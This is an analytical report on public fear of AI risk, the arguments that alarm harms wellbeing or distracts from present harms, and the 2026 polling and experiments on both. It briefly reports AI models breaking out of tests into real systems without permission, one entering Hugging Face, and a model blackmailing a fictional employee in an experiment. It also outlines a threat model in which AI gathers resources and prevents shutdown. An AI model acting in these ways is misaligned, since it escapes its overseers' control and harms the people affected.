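# Fear of AI, people's wellbeing and the case for caution about AI risk

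## The argument and the state of public fear in 2026

AI anxiety is fear or distress about artificial intelligence and its effects, including job loss, people losing control of AI systems, and catastrophe. It is not a psychiatric diagnosis. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives an example of AI anxiety, quoting a Minnesota truck driver who pictures self-driving trucks doing his job on the interstate day and night. Catastrophic AI anxiety is a narrower term for fear or distress about human survival or the collapse of society.

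Researchers, company heads and politicians have publicly warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In this report, "alarm" means any such warning, whoever gives it and whether or not it is justified. Some critics want less alarm, for two reasons. The wellbeing argument is that the fear it causes harms people. The distraction argument is that it takes attention and resources from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, misinformation, fraud and job loss. Defenders of alarm reply that distress about a danger is not evidence against it, and that people have a right to hear about dangers.

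### The wellbeing argument, step by step

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the wellbeing argument is short:

1. Alarm raises people's fear of AI.
2. That fear harms them.
3. The good that alarm does fails to outweigh this harm.
4. So people should reduce alarm.

Premise 1 is a claim about what causes fear of AI, but people can also pick up that fear from films, an employer's plans or news of what AI systems have done. They would keep those fears even if every worried researcher stopped voicing their concerns.

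The difficulty with premise 2 is establishing the size of the harm. Harms range from an uneasy evening after a news story to a year of insomnia, and anyone who wants scientists to change what they tell the public needs to know roughly how many people suffer each. Therapists report anxious patients, and someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, but neither fact shows how common these harms are.

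Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. Alarm does good if it leads to precautions that lower the chance of a disaster, so its value depends on how likely the disaster is and whether warnings change anything. A critic who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero will readily accept premise 3. Someone who thinks the danger is large may also accept it if she believes warnings make people miserable without changing policy. Counting how many people are anxious would not settle the question for either of them.

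### Three claims and two decisions

Critics of alarm about AI often fail to distinguish three claims that need separate support: that the fear is unwarranted, that it is harmful, and that people should therefore say less about the risk.

Suppose a heating engineer gets a high carbon monoxide reading beside a family's boiler and tells the parents that the boiler may be leaking. They lose a night's sleep. That is a real harm, but it has no bearing on whether the boiler leaks, which only a further test can establish. If the reading gave good grounds to suspect a leak, their fear was fitting, meaning that it matched the size and likelihood of the danger, whether or not it was pleasant or useful to feel. Their bad night doesn't show that the engineer should have kept quiet, though he might have done better to add that they could switch the boiler off and open the windows.

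The claims are independent in other ways too. An unwarranted fear can be too mild to hurt anyone. Someone who thinks the fear of AI is entirely warranted may still want fewer warnings because they believe frightened people give up.

The argument may also bear on two different decisions. One is whether to take precautions against advanced AI, which is mostly up to governments and the companies that build it. The other is whether and how to speak about the risk, which is up to anyone with an audience. Distress caused by warnings bears directly only on the decision about speaking. A government could require safety tests without giving frightening speeches, and frightening news coverage might not lead to any precautions. To draw a conclusion about precautions from this distress, a critic needs a further premise, such as that precautions themselves frighten people. But if voters support precautions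 only when someone has alarmed them, reducing alarm would also reduce protection, which would count against the critic's argument.

### Why some researchers fear a catastrophe, and what caution would involve

Developers train an advanced AI system by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and they have no reliable way to check what aims it has acquired. Some researchers argue that a system far more capable than people, with an aim its makers did not intend, would tend to gather resources and stop anyone from switching it off, because both help with almost any aim. People might then be unable to correct the mistake. That would make advanced AI an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Other researchers doubt that such aims will arise, or expect developers to catch them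 in time.

The worry became less abstract in the summer of 2026. Within about a week of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had broken out of tests and entered real computer systems without permission, according to the Associated Press report published as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The damage fell far short of a catastrophe. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails.

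That pause was a small act of caution, which means accepting drawbacks now to lower the chance of a disaster from advanced AI. Larger steps would include slower development, legally required safeguards and a halt to the most advanced work. Such caution delays the benefits of AI and reduces companies' revenue. President Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

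### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on the social platform X that he was resigning. He said he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability, and a self-improving one would build its own successors. Coxon added that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Fortune reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

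Other insiders had left the two companies over safety before, but they had smaller audiences or used milder words. This time people still inside Anthropic agreed in public. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

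Sceptics have long suspected AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt". In a poll the following week, about half of American adults said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, while 26% said the warnings were marketing.

### What Americans told pollsters

Public First ran that poll for Politico online from 13 to 15 September 2026 among 2,064 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Asked to rate the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% of respondents picked "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). That makes 63%, which news outlets rounded up to two-thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's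 *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Of those who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, against 60% of Trump voters, and equal shares of the two groups chose "almost certain". The labels are imprecise, though, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and someone who puts it at 40% could both call the risk moderate.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked about concern instead of likelihood. It found that 38% of American adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"; 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The total of 73% is the highest of the autumn, but the question said "could potentially", and a person can be somewhat concerned about a remote possibility. When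 the poll made people choose between two dangers, 52% worried about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. Neither question mentioned extinction, so people thinking only of jobs could have given the same answers as people who feared extinction.

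Support for caution depends on the options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI is already "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue for its benefits. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, reports that the public wants to slow AI but not stop it. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would probably prefer something in between. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

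### Young adults

Concern about AI has risen most among adults under 30. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 U.S. adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 and asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 55% of those under 30 were more concerned than excited, the first majority in that age group, and 11% were more excited than concerned. The more concerned share was 31% in 2021 and 29% in 2022. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021 but has used the same wording since 2022 (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026).

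The phrase "in daily life" is likely to make people think of chatbots, schoolwork and hiring, and Pew's other findings suggest that work is a large part of the worry. Among adults under 30, 73% expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. In a poll of 18- to 34-year-olds by Axios and Generation Lab, 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, though Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) also cites some research suggesting that the real share is smaller. The Pew figure is therefore good evidence that young Americans are increasingly wary of AI, but weak evidence of how many fear extinction.

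### Did the warnings raise concern?

Few pollsters asked the same question before and after Coxon's posts. Quinnipiac did, asking whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% said more harm, little changed from March, although the breakouts, the resignation and Amodei's essay all came in between. On Pew's question about daily life, the "more concerned" share of all adults jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. But both questions are about everyday AI, and a warning about extinction might frighten people badly without changing their answers.

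YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the best comparison on extinction itself. The share of liberals who worried that AI might end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. This difference fits badly with a simple version of premise 1, in which alarm frightens whoever hears it. Liberals and conservatives may have heard different warnings, or trusted different people about them. Trump, for example, has dismissed talk of existential risk.

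Fear also seems to depend on wealth and familiarity with AI. Gault (2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*) reports a Gallup finding that people in rich countries with many daily AI users tend to be more fearful for the future. The American polls are therefore a poor guide to how people feel elsewhere.

### Concern and distress

All of these figures measure the concern people report when asked, which varies with the wording of the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and found that many people choose a middle option when one is offered, as 37% did in Pew's. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

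Researchers measure distress by asking how often in recent weeks a person could not stop worrying, slept badly or struggled to work, and none of the polls above includes such a question. In a survey that ended on 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults to pick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI. Of these adults, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical", but a person can feel all three and still sleep well.

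Journalists have nonetheless drawn opposite conclusions about the public mood from similar poll results. Landymore's headline for the Politico poll described most Americans as "terrified", though Public First had asked them about a risk, not about terror. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, yet only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of the sample, and more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. This is the clearest sign in the polling that belief in the danger need not dominate a person's thinking. It does not show that these voters "don't care", because someone who lies awake over AI may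 still name the cost of living when a pollster asks about political issues.

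## The case that alarm about AI harms people

Critics of alarm say that some people who are concerned about AI are suffering because of warnings of catastrophe. These critics include two prominent AI researchers, the head of the dominant maker of AI chips, a psychologist and a communication researcher. Some of them talk about depression and hopelessness, the harms that the wellbeing argument is about, and others about lost investment or a shortage of engineers.

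### Despair and dropped plans

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award in computer science and helped invent the techniques behind modern AI, was chief AI scientist at Meta when a Twitter user posted messages from the chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. One member described "months of grief", and another had trouble sleeping, eating and concentrating. LeCun responded that prophecies of doom persuade people that catastrophe is inevitable and has no solution. "Pessimists just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*.

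LeCun conceded that nobody should dismiss a risk merely because it frightens people, since fear can focus their energy on finding solutions. He complained that the opposite was happening. His criticism therefore applies to warnings that leave people believing nothing can help, and may not apply to a frightening warning that comes with a workable remedy.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, said some people had told him they had stopped saving for retirement because they were so sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years. Others weren't saving because they expected AI to have created a world of abundance by then. Chollet blamed both on cult-like beliefs about the end of history. If the harm is that people drop their plans, critics have as much reason to object to an AI company's promises of paradise as to warnings about AI.

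The PauseAI messages are real testimony, but they are weak evidence about the public. People who join such a group were probably already more worried than most, and the person who posted the messages picked striking ones. The members are also an odd example of giving up, since they had joined a campaign to change policy. LeCun answers that most frightened people feel powerless, while a small number of well-funded "radicals" push for regulation or a halt to progress. But he objects that the radicals' proposals are impractical and that policymakers listen to them, and neither objection concerns people's wellbeing.

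LeCun returned to the subject in May 2026, by then executive chairman of AMI Labs, an AI company. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he said that "a small proportion of high school students are actually kind of depressed" because they had read that AI would take jobs and cause human extinction. He offered no data, and Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, noted that no research had yet shown how warnings about jobs affect high school students. The students LeCun described had read about both dangers, so even if he is right that they are depressed, it is unclear how much of this comes from talk of extinction.

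### From a warning to helplessness

None of these critics spells out every step between hearing a warning and giving up on the future, but combining their remarks with those of some academics gives a plausible sequence.

The case begins with repeated exposure to alarming claims. Rida Rahim, a computer science student quoted in Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'*, said that young people are "constantly exposed" to headlines about lost jobs and existential risks while teachers and employers urge them to learn AI tools. When people repeat a claim because they keep hearing it, others can find it more plausible whatever the evidence for it. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade. Fear may speed up the process. Tali Sharot, a cognitive neuroscientist, says that people under threat become highly alert to bad news and look for more of it, according to Aventine's *Newsletter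 / Issue No. 63* (2026).

Next, the person notices that she can do nothing about the threat. Sharot says people tend towards pessimism when a situation is ambiguous and stressful, and more so when they feel little control over it. That pessimism leads to helplessness because, in Sharot's account, people act when they expect something good and freeze when they expect something bad. Finally, the person withdraws. John Danaher, a philosopher of technology at the University of Galway, describes people who shut down and conclude that there is nothing they can do. Chollet's correspondents with no retirement savings would be an example.

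This sequence gives the wellbeing argument its most persuasive form. The parents with a suspect boiler could switch it off and open the windows, but a bus driver who reads that superintelligence may kill her children by 2030 can't switch off a data centre. Her sleepless nights make nobody safer, and if millions of people feel as she does, the total harm could be large. A critic who argues this way needs to show only that most of the audience can do little about the danger, not that it is unreal. Such a critic could consistently want researchers to warn governments and engineers in private while sparing everyone else. But if governments act only under public pressure, the bus driver can help by voting and writing to her senator.

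Each step is believable, but Sharot and Danaher were speaking about people in general, and neither cited a study that followed people from an AI warning to despair. A person can also leave the sequence at any point, for example by disbelieving the headline, getting bored with it, or joining a campaign. The voters who told pollsters they expected extinction, but left AI out of their top two issues, may have reached the stage of withdrawal, or they may never have been very worried.

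### Fatalism and false alarms

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, made a broader case against doomsday thinking years before the current wave of alarm. In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he wrote that the greatest danger is fatalism, because someone convinced that humanity is finished has no reason to give up fossil fuels, or anything else, to reduce the risk.

Pinker's main evidence is a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that the future looked grim and that people therefore had to concentrate on themselves and their loved ones. He doesn't give the figure for respondents who didn't expect this, so readers can't tell whether the expectation made any difference. Because the survey measured everyone only once, it also can't show whether expecting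 collapse made people gloomy or whether people who were already gloomy may have been readier to predict it. People who concentrate on their families may also still support collective measures such as a carbon tax.

Pinker also complained that writers on technological risk rarely consider the cumulative effect on people's minds of what he called the "drumbeat of doom". He quoted the environmental communicator Elin Kelsey, who said that a quarter of Australian children were so troubled that they believed the world would end before they grew up. He also cited the journalist Gregg Easterbrook's suggestion that "collapse anxiety" is a major reason Americans have not become happier as they have become richer. Pinker offers no data for this idea, which would be hard to test because so much else about American life changed over the same decades.

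Pinker also argues that false alarms can lead to disasters. Fear of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped to justify the invasion of 2003. These are serious examples, but in both, frightened governments did far too much. Pinker can hold that fear makes citizens passive and leaders reckless, but he would need to explain why they react so differently.

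Nirit Weiss-Blatt (2026), a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called "AI Panic", puts much of the blame on the media in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*. Her article reviews a documentary in which a father-to-be asks experts whether AI will end the world. She thought the filmmakers absorbed the panic when they should have investigated it. For example, an interviewee says that a model made by Anthropic learned on its own to blackmail a fictional employee in an experiment. Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers put the model under strong pressure and worked through hundreds of prompts before they got that result.

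In an earlier article about the AI panic of 2024, Weiss-Blatt compared believers in AI doom to members of doomsday cults, for whom the stress of expecting the end "wears down the ability to cope with anything else". She also objected to YouTube videos about AI doom that she said were made for children. She repeated the line about stress in *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, a Techdirt article about a campaigner whose threats led OpenAI to lock down its offices.

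She bases her claim about stress on the comparison with cults and gives no measurements. Her fact-checking supports a better argument. An exaggerated warning can frighten people without protecting them from anything, so correcting it spares them distress without making them less safe. People who think the danger is real can accept this argument too. But it only supports making warnings accurate, and an accurate warning may still terrify people.

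### Investment and careers

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which has roughly 90% of the market for AI chips. On the podcast No Priors in January 2026, he said that well-respected people had done "a lot of damage" by spreading a "doomer narrative", and that it was "not helpful to society". TechSpot reports that he also said that, with 90% of the messaging about pessimism and the end of the world, people were too scared to make the investments that would make AI safer and more useful.

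That is a claim about investment, but if Huang is right, alarm makes AI more dangerous. He named no investment that fear had prevented. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* points out that he didn't explain how putting more money into AI infrastructure would make people safer. Nvidia was also the most valuable company in the world at the time, so fear had evidently not put off investors as a whole. Huang's claim could still hold for money spent specifically on making AI safe.

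That spring, in an interview described by Ma (2026) in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, Huang granted that people who warn of an AI apocalypse are trying to help. But he said it would be "hurtful" if they persuaded graduates not to become software engineers and the United States then needed more engineers than ever. Data from the hiring site Indeed showed that demand for software engineers was rising, which supports his view that the country needs them. He gave no evidence that warnings had kept anyone out of the profession. If they had, the most likely cause would be the prediction that AI will do the coding, which a student can believe without thinking about extinction.

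Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, had made a similar point about fear of extinction in October 2023. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in The Batch, he wrote that some high school students were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might wipe out humanity, and they didn't want to be part of that. The students were taking courses designed by Kira Learning, a company Ng's fund had invested in. Their reaction, as he describes it, is closer to a moral objection than to despair. If the risk is tiny, they are turning down good careers without good reason. Their reluctance is reasonable if the risk is large, although the field would also lose people who might have worked on making AI safe.

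A shortage of engineers or investment could make people worse off in the long run, and it may belong in a full account of the harms of alarm. But it would not be evidence that anyone is anxious or depressed, and a teenager could be miserable about AI even if the industry had enough staff and money.

### Whether the warnings cause the fear

People would probably fear for their jobs even without warnings about AI. An illustrator who sees her clients switch to an image generator, for example, would be alarmed even if no researcher had warned her.

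The critics have a stronger case about catastrophic AI anxiety, because few people would come to fear human extinction just from using a chatbot. They usually get the idea from somewhere else, though not necessarily from researchers. It could come from films, and Pinker himself counts more than 250 Hollywood films about the end of the world. Danaher adds that people are pessimistic about AI on top of their anxiety about climate change, wars and political upheaval, so a student may feel hopeless for several reasons, and removing one might not help much.

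Coxon's resignation warning drew more than 100 million views, far more than roughly comparable earlier ones. Jan Leike's post with a similar message when he left OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that Coxon found an angrier audience. Public opinion had turned against data centres early in 2026, and by September 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about rising electricity rates. If Lichtenberg is right, the response to a warning depends heavily on people's existing grievances. However, views measure reach rather than fear, and he adds that an availability cascade may have increased the view counts. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not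 evidence for or against the danger.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls AI companies' warnings "doom trolling" and says they damage the mental health of tens of millions of people, though he cites no study for that number. He argues that if the companies believe their products could destroy humanity, they should stop building them and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, they are causing anxiety for profit. This argument gives the companies a reason to stop issuing warnings only if they don't believe them. If they do, the public would be right to be afraid until the companies stopped building.

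### How small the risk would have to be

Huang sees no chance of a catastrophe, so he can easily conclude that alarm does more harm than good. In July 2026 he still granted that the warnings had done their job, but said it was time for a different conversation (The News International, 2026, *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public*). He became blunter after Coxon's posts. He dismissed predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years as irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*) and put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Days later he called the predictions "hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). He does take some dangers seriously, and by October Nvidia was stepping in to prevent further breaches by AI agents (Hong, 2026,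 *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*).

Pinker is more careful. He concedes that "people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real", so he has to argue that the risk from AI isn't real. He compares an AI takeover to the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived. The world spent about $100 billion preparing, and countries that did nothing had no problems either. His first reason for the comparison is that an intelligent machine need not have the goal of dominating anyone, because people, not evolution, would design it. His second is that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would hardly give it control of everything without testing it.

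The second reason looks weaker after the breakouts of summer 2026. Pinker could reply that the tests exposed the behaviour before it did grave damage. But he also says that when someone assigns a probability to a highly improbable event in a complex system, the number mostly reflects that person's confidence. The same doubt applies to Huang's 0% and to the estimate by Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who publicly backed Coxon, that the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10%. The distress that the warnings cause is not a reason to dismiss them unless critics can also rule out Hubinger's figure.

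### Critics with money in AI

Several of these critics profit from AI. Huang's fortune has grown by nearly $100 billion since the boom began, according to Gizmodo. LeCun runs a company trying to overcome the limits of today's models, and Ng invests in AI start-ups. They, in turn, accuse people who warn about AI of self-interest. Huang suspects that AI leaders who issue warnings have "ulterior reasons", LeCun says that chief executives want their products to sound powerful, and Ng has written that alarm brings speaking fees to individuals and donations to nonprofits. Self-interest can't fully explain the wellbeing argument, since Pinker and Weiss-Blatt make versions of it and don't run AI companies.

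A financial interest is a good reason to check what someone says, and many of these claims could be checked. Researchers could test LeCun's remark about depressed students by surveying students about what they have read and how they have been sleeping. They could test Huang's claim that 90% of the messaging is gloomy by counting articles and speeches, and the result wouldn't depend on who owns shares in Nvidia.

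## The case that alarm distracts from present harms, and how it has been tested

The distraction argument does not depend on anyone being distressed. A city councillor could enjoy reading about human extinction, and the critics would still object that she spent her evening on that instead of on the face recognition software her own police force uses. Most of these critics want more regulation of AI, aimed at harms such as discrimination, fraud and exploitative work, whereas LeCun objects to campaigns for regulation.

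### From the pause letter to the Coxon resignation

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of language models, the programs behind chatbots. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, replied that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".

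DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argues that the harms are already present and "follow from the acts of people and corporations", so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". She and her three co-authors agreed with parts of the letter calling for an AI pause. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them endorsing its proposal for watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real, but complaining that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed it.

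The argument's best-known slogan came that June from a *Nature* editorial, which urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial, which the philosopher Huw Price quotes in *Big bang, low bar*, appeared a few weeks after leading researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna complained more specifically that research reports from AI companies "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", while software was already contributing to wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and wage theft.

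Bender and Hanna's 2025 book, *The AI Con*, opens at a Senate forum in late 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone in the room for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI wiping out humanity, and the answers ran from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna contrast that scene with a case from January 2020, when Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters after software matched his driving licence photo to footage of a theft that someone else had committed. In 2023 another false match led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and was held for eleven hours. Bender and Hanna call p(doom) "a ruse" that leaves people too distracted to see such harms.

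These cases are good evidence of harm, but they don't show that alarm about AI distracted people from it. Police arrested Williams almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, and most of the public alarm about extinction came even later. Fear of extinction was probably not what had kept lawmakers from restricting face recognition by then.

Within a week of Coxon's resignation, the science writer Philip Ball revived the argument in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He wants urgent legislation against dangers such as fraud, deepfakes and the generation of child sexual abuse images. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who argues that existential claims can create a smokescreen for these dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. Bender had described the distraction as deliberate in a 2023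 post quoted by the press magazine CJR, writing that "AI bros" scream "Look a monster!" to draw eyes away from data theft and energy use. Ball, by contrast, thinks that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. His version is easier to test because it doesn't require evidence about anyone's motives.

Ball also complains that people who picture a machine with a will of its own may forget to ask what the company did wrong. News reports said that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had "gone rogue". Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that the usual safeguards against hacking were off and that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. By October he was arguing, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, that the AI industry had set the terms of the whole debate. His point about blame is a good one,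 but it doesn't show that the larger danger is imaginary. People who fear a catastrophe also worry about companies that leave capable systems connected to the internet by mistake.

### Extinction talk as advertising

Many of the same critics say that talk of extinction helps to sell AI. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender argued that telling people a system could kill everyone also tells them it is very powerful. In her view, "doomers" and "boosters" agree that AI is imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about the outcome.

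Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, connected this idea to the stock market in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering public share offerings. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that companies with such enormous valuations need people to believe in enormously powerful technology. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. He accepts that the risk may be real, and says that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, whether or not the speaker intends it.

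The claim that the warnings work as advertising doesn't show whether they are true, since a true warning could also be good publicity. Nor does it show that they distract from present harms, because an investor impressed by talk of extinction may be just as worried about deepfakes as before. Serazio gives no evidence that warnings have won over any customers or investors. Huang believes gloomy talk has instead scared investment away, but he has no better evidence.

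Serazio's own research gives some reason for doubt. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Some advertised help with organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. Companies therefore seem to promise convenience when they advertise to consumers. Talk of extinction might still impress investors, who care more about how powerful the technology could become because they are buying a share of future profits.

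### What alarm might take away

"Distraction" could mean any of these:

- **Public concern.** People who hear about extinction worry less about discrimination, misinformation or fraud.
- **Money and staff.** Funders and researchers move from present harms to catastrophic ones.
- **Lawmakers' time.** Legislators and regulators spend hours on extinction that they would otherwise have spent on present harms.

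We can infer little about public concern, legislative attention or foundation funding from evidence about the other two. Voters could be furious about deepfakes while their legislature holds hearings on superintelligence, and a foundation could redirect its grants without any voter noticing.

All three are also claims about what would have happened without the alarm. If funding for work on discrimination doubled during a year of extinction headlines, a critic could still say that it would otherwise have tripled. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper that examines the distraction argument premise by premise, finds it "largely unsupported" because attention to present harms has held steady or grown. That trend disproves the claim that alarm pushed present harms out of view, but not the claim that they would have received more attention without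 it. An experiment can address this by giving similar people different things to read.

### Public concern: the Zurich experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three such experiments online in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

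Each experiment had four groups. Three read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in quality or sensationalism.

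Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it, a measure the researchers call capability. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how probable an outcome was with how bad it would be. So in May they asked separately about likelihood (the chance of the outcome within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened). The June experiment used all three measures.

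The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed these ratings. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually count a result below 0.05 as a finding. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that several could fall below 0.05 by chance, so the p-values here include their correction for multiple tests.

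| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Present harms: capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Present harms: capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
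| Present harms: capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms: likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Present harms: likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms: impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Present harms: impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines changed people's views about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven ratings rose, although only the February rise is large enough to rule out chance.

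The exception is the fall in May, when readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms lower by 0.42 points out of ten. The fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and on its own it would have been respectable evidence for the critics. But the larger June experiment found a slight rise on the same question. Its uncorrected p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so the June result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points.

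People also began with more concern about present harms. In June participants rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and present harms as more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if they were picturing the end of humanity. Perhaps many of them weren't, or perhaps a ten-point scale makes it hard to separate very bad outcomes from much worse ones.

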